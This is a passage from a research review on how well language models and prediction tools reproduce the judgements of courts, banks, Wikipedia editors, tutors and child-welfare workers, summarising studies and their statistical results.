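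For each magistrate, the researchers found every simple decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions) that predicted the decisions nearly as well as the best one. In about 18 per cent of cases, none of these trees matched the magistrate's decision. The researchers read the records of 100 such cases and traced all of them to mistakes on forms, events outside the county, or details missing from the court's database. For example, two men were charged with family assault, and a magistrate released only one of them without requiring money because the other's attack was much more violent. The database listed both attacks as the same class of offence.

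The researchers then dropped all the cases that no good decision tree could predict. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, trees at most five questions deep matched at least 85 per cent of the remaining decisions. The researchers conclude that the magistrates generally behave like algorithms.

That conclusion is too strong, because Manchanda and colleagues had first removed the cases that didn't fit. If a tree is right about 85 per cent of the remaining 82 per cent of cases and wrong about all the others, it is right about only 70 per cent overall. Many of the dropped cases, which they regard as noise, seem to be ones in which a magistrate was responding sensibly to an unrecorded fact. A court that used the trees to make decisions would treat the two assaults alike.

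The magistrates also followed different rules. Outcomes in two similar cases matched about 76 per cent of the time when the same magistrate heard both, but only about 55 per cent of the time when different magistrates heard them. Cases that look similar in the data may differ in ways it doesn't record, but that affects both figures, so much of the gap between them probably comes from the magistrates.

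A model trained on all 21 magistrates would therefore learn a blend of their judgements that may match none of them. More rules might not make the magistrates agree. Spangher and colleagues cite research on food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60 per cent of the time. Having inspectors review one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

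Copying the magistrates could also reproduce unequal treatment. Whether a defendant was African American was among the 15 most useful predictors for 12 of the 21 magistrates. This doesn't prove that those magistrates considered race, because race may be related to facts missing from the data. But using race could still help a model match their decisions.

### Comparing a court's weights with a model's

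A model can reach the same verdict as an institution for different reasons. Weller and Barkett therefore compared how a court and language models weighed the features of cases, as well as their verdicts. They took 1,000 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights about the right to a fair trial, half of which found a violation. A language model coded each case for 45 yes-or-no features, including some about delay and access to a lawyer. The researchers then used regression to estimate how much weight the court gave each feature. They asked ten language models to decide the same cases and used the same method to estimate how much weight the models gave each feature.

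They compared the two sets of weights by *cosine similarity*:

cos *θ* = (**c** · **m**) / (|**c**| |**m**|)

**c** is the vector of the court's weights and **m** is the vector of the model's. The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of each pair of weights, and the bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths. Suppose there are only two features, delay and lack of a lawyer, and the court gives them weights of 3 and 1. A model with weights of 6 and 2 scores 1, because the proportions are the same. A model with weights of 1 and 3 scores 0.6, and one with weights of −3 and −1 scores −1.

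The ten models' scores ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini, a larger model from the same developer. Neither price nor performance on general benchmarks predicted them. Models whose weights were closer to the court's also reached its verdict more often.

The researchers then told each model which features had been strong, moderate or weak indicators in the court's past decisions. Eight of the ten models moved closer to the court, and the improvement was statistically significant for three that had started further away. GPT-5.4-nano rose to about 0.70, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from −0.06 to about 0.63. Showing the models how their weights differed from the court's and asking them to correct themselves was less reliable, and made Grok 4.1 Fast much worse.

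So models can pick up some of a court's priorities from a short written summary. But the court has spent decades publishing its reasoning, which makes this an easier test than learning the customs of a small staff. The 45 features also capture only part of its judgement, since a regression using them predicted the verdicts with an AUC of 0.714. If the judges gave weight to something nobody had listed, a model could ignore it and still get a high similarity score.

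### When a faithful copy would be wrong

The same method gave very different results on a German dataset of 1,000 consumer credit cases, each labelled a good or bad risk. On a sample with equal numbers of each, a regression classified 71.5 per cent of cases correctly, while five language models got only 44 to 54 per cent right. The models' similarity scores ranged from −0.25 to 0.06, and none rose above 0.21 after the researchers gave the models the weights.

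The meaning of this failure depends on what the labels record. Weller and Barkett treat them as the bank's own past decisions, but credit datasets often record whether borrowers later repaid, a possibility their paper does not discuss. If the labels are the bank's ratings, the weights describe its decision policy, and the models failed to copy it. If the labels record repayment, the weights describe which borrowers tended to repay, and the results show only that the models predicted repayment badly. Until it is clear what the labels record, the credit results can't be taken as evidence about whether models can copy an institution's policy.

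The weights raise an ethical problem on either reading. Sex and marital status together had a weight of 0.16 and foreign-worker status 0.13, about as much as housing or length of employment. These figures give the size of each weight but not its direction, so they don't show which groups were disadvantaged. If the labels are past ratings, a model could be very accurate by repeating old discrimination. If they record repayment, foreign-worker status might help to predict it, but a bank would still need to consider whether judging applicants on that basis is lawful or fair, which can't be determined from the model's accuracy.

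The models did not copy these weights even when told about them. The weight on foreign-worker status fell for four of the five models, and the weight on sex and marital status hardly changed. Other weights did move towards the dataset's policy. The average weight on the applicant's current account rose from 0.18 to 0.35, and the weight on the length of the loan from 0.06 to 0.18. Weller and Barkett suggest that the models may have learned that characteristics such as sex and foreign-worker status shouldn't influence credit decisions. They leave open whether the models were resisting discrimination or were poor at adopting an unfamiliar policy.

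This selective copying may be welcome in a bank, but it could also lead a model to disregard an institution's unusual but legitimate values. A library might tell its software to give great weight to people who never borrow anything, and the software might give them less. Asking the model for its reasons may not reveal this. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated foreign-worker status as highly important in 57 per cent of the credit cases, although the models' decisions gave it less weight, on average, than the dataset's policy did. An institution that wants to know which of its values a model has adopted should therefore examine many of the model's decisions as well as its explanations.

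## Experiments that give models rules, cases or expert explanations

Comparing a model with old records shows how closely it matches an institution, but not what would make it match better. To find that out, researchers have to vary what the model reads. Some have given it an institution's written rules, and others have given it the papers from a court case or transcripts of experts at work.

### Wikipedia's neutrality policy

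Wikipedia's volunteers have written down an unusual amount of what they value. Their neutrality policy tells editors not to state opinions as facts, and it comes with tutorials and worked examples. Editors still argue about how to apply it. Over three years, they made 142 rewrites of 39 facts in the article on clean coal technology.

Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Like an AI*, tested whether language models could apply Wikipedia's neutrality policy. They took passages from Wikipedia's history that an editor had flagged as biased, each paired with that editor's neutral rewrite. In the first task, three models labelled 300 passages as biased or neutral. In some prompts the researchers only asked about neutrality, in some they included the policy word for word, and in some they also described the kinds of biased language in the dataset. They added ten labelled examples on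 the same topic to half the prompts.

None of this made the models much more accurate. The models were right 58 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and the best combination reached about 64. GPT-4 scored 59 per cent with the plainest prompt, 63 with the policy, and 59 with the policy and examples, but differences this small could be due to chance. Adding examples reduced the share of passages that ChatGPT 3.5 called biased from 83 per cent to 59, but the model hardly improved at identifying which passages were biased.

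These models date from early 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. It is also unclear what a good score would have been. In an older study, people asked to find the one biased word in a Wikipedia edit succeeded only 37 per cent of the time. And a "neutral" passage in the test was one editor's rewrite, which another editor might have changed again.

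GPT-4 did better at rewriting. When given biased passages, it removed 79 per cent of the words that Wikipedia editors had removed. But it made many changes that the editors had not, though it was told to change as little as possible. Editors mostly cut words, while GPT-4 added more than it cut. When people recruited online compared the two versions without knowing who had written which, they found GPT-4's more neutral 70 per cent of the time and more fluent 61 per cent of the time. Ashkinaze and colleagues thought GPT-4 sometimes applied the policy more thoroughly than the editors had.

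GPT-4's Wikipedia edits might well seem good to a reader who sees only the finished sentence. But another volunteer has to check every phrase it added in case it made something up, and it removed much more of the original writer's text than the policy required. Leaving other people's work alone where possible is also part of how Wikipedia runs, and a model can't learn that from a definition of neutrality.

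Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025), in *LLMs in Wikipedia*, interviewed 16 editors who had used language models in their editing. The editors' experience ranged from about ten edits to more than 159,000. Experienced editors used the models to take on a wider range of work and knew how to make the output fit Wikipedia's norms. Newcomers used the models to make up for what they didn't know, but they hadn't yet learned to judge whether the output was acceptable, and other editors rejected their work.

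The sixteen interviews suggest that when model-written text fitted Wikipedia's norms, the unwritten knowledge often came from the person checking it, though they can't show how common this is. Zhou and colleagues also worry about how editors learn these norms. Newcomers to Wikipedia usually start with small tasks and pick up the norms gradually, like Oakeshott's apprentice. If a model does those tasks, the next generation of editors may be less able to check its work.

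### Advice without the community's rules

Van Nuenen (2026), in *Recognition Without Authorization*, gave models no rules, because he wanted to compare their ordinary advice with that of a Reddit forum where people describe trouble with their partners and readers vote on the replies. Its readers favour blunt answers. The top reply began "Girl run!!!" when a 19-year-old wrote that her boyfriend called weekends with his family "non-negotiable", although he knew that large groups made her severely anxious.

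Four models answered 11,565 posts. Van Nuenen compared each answer with the highest-voted reply that was long enough to count as advice, using lists of words and phrases to measure their style. Two people who compared 50 pairs of replies nearly always agreed about which was more certain, or more in favour of leaving. The models noticed many of the same problems as the commenters, and often used terms such as "gaslighting" and "red flags" about as frequently. But the commenters used about five times as much language urging or permitting action as language offering sympathy, while the models used roughly four times as much language offering sympathy as language urging or permitting action. On 153 posts where at least 70 per cent of the comments favoured leaving, the models recommended it about half as often as the top commenters did.

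The gap grew as the required level of agreement rose, from 0.17 on posts where half the comments favoured leaving to 0.34 where at least 80 per cent did. Some of that growth comes from the method, because van Nuenen selected the posts by how many people said to leave. But a model that shared the forum's judgement would also have favoured leaving more strongly as agreement rose.

The models had little chance to learn that judgement. They were inexpensive models, not the most advanced ones, and they received only the text of each post, with no request to reply as a Reddit commenter. Van Nuenen chose this setup to measure their default behaviour, so the study provides little evidence of how well a model could learn the forum's norms from its rules or votes. Van Nuenen suggests that safety training and training on text from many different sources both contributed to the cautious default.

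The forum isn't clearly right either. Its members hear one side of each story and tend to assume that the person is able to leave, and its voting system rewards certainty. Van Nuenen uses it as a comparison, not as a standard of good advice. But someone in danger may need to hear "leave", and suggesting better communication instead is also a position. An institution that installs a model that gives such advice takes on that position too. For example, librarians who would tell a visitor "this letter is a scam, don't pay" might find that their software advises him to reflect on his options.

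### Judges, students and GPT-4o

Lawyers have long disputed how far judges follow the law and how far they follow their own sense of fairness. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, tested this on US federal judges. Each judge had 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real case from an international tribunal. The researchers varied which side a fairly weak precedent favored and whether the case papers described a sympathetic or an unsympathetic defendant. The defendant's character had no legal bearing on the appeal.

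The precedent had no detectable effect, while the rate at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's character.

*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared the 31 judges with 91 students from elite law schools and found that the students did the opposite. Posner and Saran then gave the same case to GPT-4o in *Judge AI* (2025).

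| | Did precedent affect decisions? | Did sympathy affect decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 federal judges | Not detectably | Yes |
| 91 law students | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | Yes | No |

Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the AI model Claude drafted and Posner and Saran edited, GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts and then dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

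In a second experiment, which used a more ordinary case, Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a dispute about a car accident. The judges had to work out which state's law applied. Depending on where the imaginary court sat, they were supposed to use either a firm rule (the law of the place of the accident) or a looser standard (the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case). The researchers found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did.

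Posner and Saran gave this case to newer models, including GPT-5, in their 2026 paper *Silicon Formalism*. GPT-5 followed the law every time. In a lecture that April, Posner said that the human judges had been inconsistent and had sometimes got the facts or the law wrong (University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*). Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, though they accept that a loose standard gives judges some discretion.

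### Error or unwritten value?

The judges may simply have made mistakes. People who appeal to a court expect it to apply the same law to the likeable and the unlikeable. If the judges thought a defendant's character should count, they could have said so in their written reasons, where the losing side could challenge it, but they did not. Some departures from the law also look more like habit than wisdom. Spamann and Klerman (2023), in a summary of the accident study, note that judges who were meant to apply the looser standard tended to apply the older, firm rule.

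The evidence that sympathy sways judges is also thin. The 31 judges were split among four versions of the case, about eight to each. Sympathy made no detectable difference to the 61 judges in the accident case. The weak effect of precedent is better established. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann and colleagues, 2021) found no effect of precedent among 299 judges from seven countries.

Posner and Saran argue that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because it lets judges depart from rules that would lead to morally or socially bad results (quoted in Norton and Rapoport, 2025). They also point out that GPT-4o decided much as the students did. They conclude that unless students are better judges than the professionals, GPT-4o must be a worse judge.

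That conclusion does not follow, because professionals may be better judges overall without being better in every way they differ from students. Experienced drivers, for example, signal less than learners but are safer for other reasons.

The accident case offers a better candidate for an unwritten value. Klerman and Spamann (2021) reported in a working paper that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap on damages. These departures all favored the injured person, and a judge could defend them in public by arguing that injured people should get back what they lost. Sympathy for one war-crimes defendant over another is much harder to defend. But even if judges do hold this value, that doesn't entitle them to act on it. A legislature that has capped damages has already considered the argument for full compensation and decided that something else matters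 more.

Neither experiment can show whether a pattern in the judges' decisions reflects a value or a bias. Holste and Spamann (2023), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, warn that when a study leaves much of the variation in decisions unexplained, the cause could be the law or something else. It would help to show judges the pattern in their decisions and ask whether they would put it in a written opinion. A pattern they defended could be a value, while one that embarrassed them would probably be a bias. Until someone has done that, training a model to match the judges more closely would mean copying the pattern without knowing what it reflects.

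The experiments also measure only the decision. Norton, the chief judge of a US bankruptcy court, told Rapoport, a law professor, that when the law compels a bad result she will "hold my nose and do it". But she has other ways to act on her view. She may rule orally instead of publishing an opinion, add a footnote saying she dislikes the result, or urge the higher court to think again. Often she has already warned the lawyers that they might regret the ruling and should settle. If only her decisions were recorded, she might look as formal as GPT-4o, and the data would omit most of what makes her a good judge.

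### Why the models judge like students

Posner's explanation is that AI systems learn the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions. The judges in the first experiment left the defendant's character out of their reasons even though it apparently affected their decisions. A model trained on such reasons would learn that character is irrelevant. Law students read the same kind of opinions and have spent little time in the settings where judges learn what the opinions leave out.

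If that is right, different evidence would have helped GPT-4o more than a better instruction. Posner and Saran told it to act like a judge but, judging by their published summaries, did not show it how judges had decided similar cases. Other models moved closer to the European Court of Human Rights when Weller and Barkett told them which features had mattered to that court. The failed prompts therefore show the limits of telling one 2024 model to be less formal, but leave open whether a model could learn judges' habits from a large set of decisions.

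The models' adherence to the law also has limits where the law is unclear. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) describes an experiment that Suttle ran with the computer scientist David Lillis, using real appeals that had divided the judges. Four AI models of varying quality wrote arguments for each side, and other models acted as judges. The researchers assigned the advocates at random and ran the procedure 24,000 times, so any tendency to favour one advocate had to come from the arguments and not the merits of the case. All 20 AI judges tested were open to persuasion. The stronger advocate typically won between 58 and 71 per cent of the time, and the strongest beat the weakest between 63 and over 90 per cent of the time.

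Suttle doesn't know whether human judges would be harder to sway, because nobody has run the same test on them. But his results make it misleading to call the models pure formalists. GPT-5 found the answer in the accident case, where the law provided one. Where the law leaves a real choice, an institution's own values ought to guide the decision, but these models seem to have given a good deal of weight to which side argued better, which favours people who can pay for good lawyers.

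### Learning from tutors at work

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, gave a model records of mathematics tutoring with children in the first to fifth grades, which are closer to what an apprentice sees. Each record ends with a child's mistake, the reply a novice tutor gave, and the reply an expert teacher would have given instead. The researchers who collected the records had also interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step guide.

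GPT-4o read 320 of these conversations and wrote its own guide to how the experts think. It wrote a second guide without seeing any conversations, and a third from the same 320 conversations that was required to have exactly three steps, like the experts' guide. In the first study, GPT-4o used each guide to reply to mistakes in 122 new conversations, then graded the replies from 0 to 10 for how useful, caring and human-sounding they were. The table shows how far replies based on GPT-4o's first guide outscored the alternatives on average.

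| Alternative | Lead of the guide from conversations |
|---|---|
| No guide | 0.716 |
| The experts' own replies | 0.675 |
| GPT-4o's guide written without conversations | 0.284 |
| The experts' three-step guide | 0.246 |
| GPT-4o's three-step guide from conversations | 0.093 |

The second study tested whether the guides could teach people. Cho and colleagues recruited novices who had never tutored mathematics, and analysed replies from 456 of them. Each novice saw three worked examples, with one of the guides or none, and then replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o graded the replies for usefulness and caring. Novices without a guide scored 0.843 below the experts. Those with the experts' guide scored 0.429 below, and those with GPT-4o's guide from conversations scored 0.088 above, which is 0.517 higher than the group with the experts' guide. The uncertainty around each figure is large, and Cho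 and colleagues caution that they have not shown the novices to be as good as experts.

The advantage of GPT-4o's guide over the experts' guide was mostly in caring. In the first study, it was 0.448 for caring and 0.170 for usefulness, though the usefulness difference could be due to chance. In the second study, it was 0.818 for caring, with no clear difference in usefulness. The reason is in the guides' instructions. The second of GPT-4o's eight steps tells the tutor to acknowledge the child's effort, and the last tells the tutor to end with encouragement. In the experts' guide, encouraging and motivating the student are just two items in long lists of options.

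When interviewers asked the four experts how they decide what to do, the experts may have talked about strategy and taken kindness for granted. Collins would call this relational knowledge, because the experts could have stated it but nobody thought to mention it. Cho and colleagues instead take their results as support for Polanyi's view that people know more than they can tell. That explanation is less likely, because any tutor can tell a trainee to praise the attempt before correcting it.

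One of the paper's checks supports this explanation. The researchers replaced GPT-4o's guide with general tips on correcting students, taken from a Georgia college's training page for tutors. Replies based on the tips scored about as well overall as those based on GPT-4o's guide, but 0.312 higher for caring and 0.404 lower for usefulness. GPT-4o's guide was only 0.170 ahead of the experts' guide for usefulness, so the experts' guide probably beat the tips on that measure too. The experts had put much of the harder part of the job into words, and the college's page already covered a good deal of what they left out.

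### How far to trust the grader

GPT-4o wrote the guide, wrote the replies in the first study and graded everything, so its grades may have been biased toward its own preferences. To check, Cho and colleagues had eight people with experience of tutoring mathematics rate 40 replies without knowing where each came from. Their rankings correlated fairly well with GPT-4o's overall (0.71) and for caring (0.79), but less well for usefulness (0.54). The researchers also had another company's model, Grok 4 Fast, regrade both studies, and the pattern was similar.

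These checks make it unlikely that the results come only from GPT-4o preferring its own writing, but they don't confirm the size of the gains. Forty replies of very mixed quality are enough to show that a grader can tell good from bad, but not that it can detect a quarter-point difference. Agreement was also only moderate on usefulness, which probably matters most to whether a child learns.

The experts' own low scores are harder to interpret. GPT-4o may have combined the best habits of many teachers and written better replies than any one of them usually does. Or the scale may give points for things that experts leave out for good reason. A teacher who writes only "Try 6 times 9 first" might lose points for warmth, although that is exactly the hint the child needs. Neither study gave the replies to children to see what they learned, which would help show which explanation is right.

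### What examples add to rules

Ten labelled passages barely helped models judge Wikipedia's neutrality, while 320 conversations clearly improved GPT-4o's guide to tutoring. The number of examples is part of the reason. Guides based on one to three conversations gave unstable results, usually near or below the experts' level, and results settled above that level with larger sets. The tutoring examples also contained more information, because each showed a novice's reply and an expert's reply to the same mistake. A label of "biased" or "neutral" doesn't show which word the editor disliked. The tasks differed too, since many different tutoring replies can score well, while each Wikipedia passage had one right answer.

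This suggests that institutions would benefit from keeping records of corrections. A library could save a trainee's draft reply to a difficult visitor together with the version Ruth would have sent.

Stronger models may need fewer examples of common practice. When Cho and colleagues repeated the first study with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the guide written from conversations again did better than the experts' guide. But it was no longer clearly better than the guide each model had written without seeing any conversations. Those models seem to have already learned what good tutors generally do. Examples should matter more for customs specific to one place. This experiment did not test such customs, since tutors in many places are kind to a child who has made a mistake.

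All these tasks are also short. A tutor replies to one mistake, a judge decides one appeal, and an editor fixes one passage. A mission often becomes clear only over months, when people have to give up one good thing to keep another. GPT-4o's guide has the tutor begin by acknowledging the child's effort, which is sensible for a single reply. But a teacher who has heard the same child guess at the same sum for six weeks might decide praise is no longer helping and ring the parents.

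In the same way, a model given transcripts of Ruth's Tuesday sessions could probably write a useful page for new volunteers, perhaps with advice to let a child finish the sentence before correcting a word. The page would help them run the session, but it would not help the head librarian decide whether to cut the session or the film evening if the budget fell by a tenth.

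## Prediction tools in child protection, hospitals and colleges

Hospitals and public agencies were using software to decide who gets help well before language models could give advice. The best-known failure, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in Science in 2019, was a commercial tool that American hospitals used to pick patients for a programme of extra care. It failed because it was trained to predict the cost of each patient's care, while the programme was meant for patients with the greatest health needs.

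Cost and need differ because some sick people get less treatment than others. At the hospital Obermeyer and colleagues studied, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those the tool selected automatically. The researchers calculated that the share would have been 46.5 per cent if equally sick patients had had an equal chance of selection. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mix of health and cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 per cent.

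Fixing this required no tacit knowledge. Anyone at the hospital could have said that extra care should go to the sickest patients, and the records already listed their illnesses, so a better label removed most of the problem. Child-protection agencies have a harder task, because no database records whether a visit today would help a particular child.

### What the Allegheny tool predicts

Workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls warrant an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) explain in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that it combines two models. One estimates the chance that the agency will remove a child from home, and the other the chance that someone will report the child again. Both draw on county records such as past welfare contact, criminal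 history and mental health care. The tool turns the estimates into scores from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest score for any child on the call. If the removal score is 18 or more, the tool marks the call for "mandatory" investigation, which the worker can skip only with a supervisor's approval.

The worker has to decide whether this call justifies a visit now, which is not what the score predicts. That decision depends on what the caller has just said, how many families the agency can visit, and whether someone visited this family recently. The law also requires an investigation of some allegations, such as sexual abuse, whatever the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore warn against treating every departure from the score as distrust of the tool.

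Removing a child is the agency's own decision, so a model trained with removal as the label could also repeat the agency's past biases, just as a model trained on a bank's own ratings could repeat the bank's.

### When the scores were wrong

After the launch, the county discovered that a fault had been giving the tool wrong data, often zeros in place of records of past events. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. The county was open about the fault, so De-Arteaga and colleagues could compare the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen. They analysed 11,802 calls, leaving out those on which workers had no choice.

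Workers responded to the tool by shifting their visits towards families with higher scores, though they investigated about 45 per cent of calls both before and after its launch. Among calls with a correct removal score of 18 or more, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

Workers were also good at noticing when a score was too low. Among calls showing a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have had a higher score, and about 30 per cent of the rest. Investigators' findings supported these choices, as they accepted more than half of the underscored families for services, compared with 15 per cent of the others they visited in that range. Workers were less good at noticing scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale, where they investigated 66 per cent of all calls marked mandatory but 57 per cent of those marked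 mandatory by mistake.

These corrections mostly show workers' knowledge of the facts. Workers heard the call and could look up the family's history in the county's database, which was correct even when the tool had misread it. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who learn the job with a score already on the screen will check it as carefully.

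### What workers say and write

*Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (Saxena, Moon and colleagues, 2023) cites an interview study by Kawakami and colleagues in which Allegheny's hotline workers relied more on their understanding of a family's circumstances than on the tool's predicted risk. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) reports that the workers had received little information about how the tool worked, found it unreliable, and made a game of working it out together.

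Saxena, Moon and colleagues used software to look for themes in caseworkers' notes from an agency in the American Midwest. The notes described risks that standard data on families omit, including some that the child-welfare system creates. For example, caseworkers watched parents closely, and parents had little say in decisions. Federal law also directs states to move to end parents' rights once a child has spent 15 of the last 22 months in foster care, so a long wait for a required parenting class could lead to a family losing its child. A risk score calculated only once misses risks that change over time in this way.

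Saxena and colleagues advise against using caseworkers' notes to predict maltreatment, because the notes have gaps and contain caseworkers' biases. Parents don't write the notes, so a language model that learned from them would learn only the caseworkers' account of a relationship in which parents have much less power.

Drawing on two years of fieldwork at a child-welfare agency, Saxena and Guha found that caseworkers did extra work to fix problems algorithms had caused. But one simple tool, built around caseworkers' decisions and an understanding of trauma, led to better outcomes after the agency had invested heavily in using it properly. According to a 2021 survey by the American Civil Liberties Union, 26 states had considered predictive tools for child welfare and 11 were using them. Los Angeles County and Illinois had already abandoned theirs, and Oregon did the same in June 2022.

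### A randomised trial in Colorado

The strongest evidence that such a tool can help children comes from a large county in Colorado. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, studied a tool there that is similar to Allegheny's. The tool scores children from 1 to 20 on their chance of being removed from home within two years. That chance ranges from under 0.5 per cent for a score of 1 to 48 per cent for a score of 20. The tool relies mainly on the family's past contact with the agency and uses no information about the current allegation.

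Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports and agree on which families to investigate. For 17 months from November 2020, a random draw determined whether the team could see a family's scores. Families who were reported again kept their original assignment. The trial covered 4,681 children, and teams wrote down the score in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see it.

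Grimon and Mills then tracked the children through statewide hospital records. They built an index of harm from six kinds of visit that researchers associate with maltreatment, including injuries and exposure to drugs.

| Outcome | Effect of letting teams see the score |
|---|---|
| Index of harm | 0.05 standard deviations lower (*p* = 0.046) |
| Hospital admissions for injury | 21% fewer (*p* = 0.068) |
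| Children in the worst 1% of the index | 60% fewer (*p* = 0.004) |
| Share of children investigated | No detectable change |
| Investigated children found to have an injury | Up from about 6% to 11% |

The teams investigated about 30 per cent of children overall and, surprisingly, the rate hardly varied with the score, whether or not they could see it. But when teams had seen the score, the children they decided not to investigate later came to less harm, so the teams were evidently better at recognising who was safe.

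Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised a family's history and left the team more time to think about what had changed. Teams with the score were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody in their discussion notes, and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time or urgency, such as "new" and "prior". Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those in which the team noted uncertainty. Teams may also have been considering how much a visit would help, which is a different question from how much danger a child is in. Of the children with the highest score, 30 per cent had already had an investigation in the previous year. But the trial can't show whether the score itself helped or whether any reminder to consider the family's history would have helped as much.

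The main result barely reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, and none of the six kinds of visit reaches it alone. Grimon and Mills had registered those six outcomes in advance, but not the index that combines them or the analysis of the worst 1 per cent. However, all six moved in the right direction, and the hospital records came from outside the agency, so the teams could not have improved the results just by recording cases differently. The trial found no clear effect on removals or repeat reports, though it was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals.

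Grimon and Mills could not test the algorithm without the workers, for legal and practical reasons. Their estimates suggest that the algorithm alone would have done worse than the teams did with it.

### Where the studies disagree

Workers' decisions moved closer to the score in Allegheny but not in Colorado, and the rules probably explain much of the difference. Allegheny required workers to get approval before skipping a high-scoring call, while Colorado's training taught workers through examples not to decide by the score alone. The Allegheny study compared decisions before and after the launch, so another change at the same time could also have contributed, although the researchers knew of no change in policy.

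The two studies also imply different standards of success. If Colorado's managers had judged the tool by how often teams followed it, they would have concluded that the teams were ignoring it, but the hospital records suggest that it helped. An agency that rewarded workers for agreeing with the score might have lost the benefit.

Evidence on race is mixed, so an agency can't assume that its workers will be less biased than its software, or the reverse. De-Arteaga and colleagues found little change in racial disparities after Allegheny launched its tool. Saxena and Guha cite a later study by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, which found that the tool's recommendations were racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding them. In the Colorado trial, the score seemed to reduce a racial disparity in the teams' decisions. Without the score, teams were about 60 percentage points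 more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children. With it, the rates were similar. But the trial included only about 170 Black children, and one of the groups compared may have had as few as 23.

### A test for what experts know

Workers often say that they know things the computer doesn't. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a way to check. Let *X* be the recorded features of a case, *Y* what eventually happens, and *Ŷ* the expert's prediction. If the expert has no useful information beyond the record, then

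*Y* ⫫ *Ŷ* | *X*

which means that, among cases with the same recorded features, the expert's prediction gives no further information about the outcome. The test looks for evidence against this:

1. Pair up cases that have the same recorded features, or nearly the same.
2. Count the expert's mistakes.
3. Toss a coin for each pair, and on heads swap the expert's two predictions.
4. Count the mistakes again, and repeat the shuffling many times.
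5. Work out how often a shuffled set has as few mistakes as the real one. If this almost never happens, the expert can tell apart cases that look identical in the data.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to emergency rooms with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine facts such as pulse and blood pressure. The researchers treated a decision to admit a patient as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or have to return after going home.

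The doctors were less accurate than a simple rule based on the score. They admitted 86 per cent of patients and were right 55 per cent of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60 per cent of the time and would still have caught 98 per cent of the serious cases. Yet the test showed that the doctors knew something the score left out. In 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine facts, swapping the decisions changed the number of mistakes in 44 pairs, and in 42 of those the number rose. A result like that would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tries. The doctors may, for example, have asked patients whether they took blood thinners, which make bleeding more dangerous and aren't part of the score.

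An expert can be less accurate than a formula and still know something that would improve it. Alur and colleagues illustrate this with an outcome that is the sum of a recorded quantity, an unrecorded quantity and some noise. The formula uses the exact value of the recorded quantity. The expert sees both quantities but notices only whether each is high or low. The formula can be more accurate than the expert, even though it leaves out the unrecorded quantity.

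The test works less well when cases have many recorded features, because close matches become rare. It also assumes that the expert's decision doesn't affect the outcome. In child protection, a visit may prevent the injury the worker feared, and the test would then count a good decision as a mistake.

### What advisers' records cannot prove

Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, extended the idea to experts who are trying to change outcomes. They studied a trial at Georgia State University in which 520 students got intensive advising, supported by software that flagged students at risk, and 517 got ordinary advising. The first group's grade averages were 0.16 points higher after four years, and its graduation rate was 7 per cent higher after six. Ten other institutions ran the same programme without a significant benefit, which raises the question of what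 Georgia State's advisers were doing.

One adviser learned that a student had a medical condition and couldn't walk far, and helped the student choose classes in nearby buildings. Schechtman and colleagues call such an action *expertly targeted* if it improves the student's outcome, if the adviser chose it because of information the software lacked, and if it helps more because of that information.

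They prove that nobody can establish this from records of students' features, advisers' actions and later results alone. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose half of a group of similar students are advised to see a tutor, and 80 per cent of them pass, compared with 60 per cent of the rest. Any of these stories would produce that record:

- Half the students have a problem that only the adviser knows about. Tutoring raises their pass rate from 40 to 80 per cent and does nothing for anyone else, and the adviser sends exactly those students.
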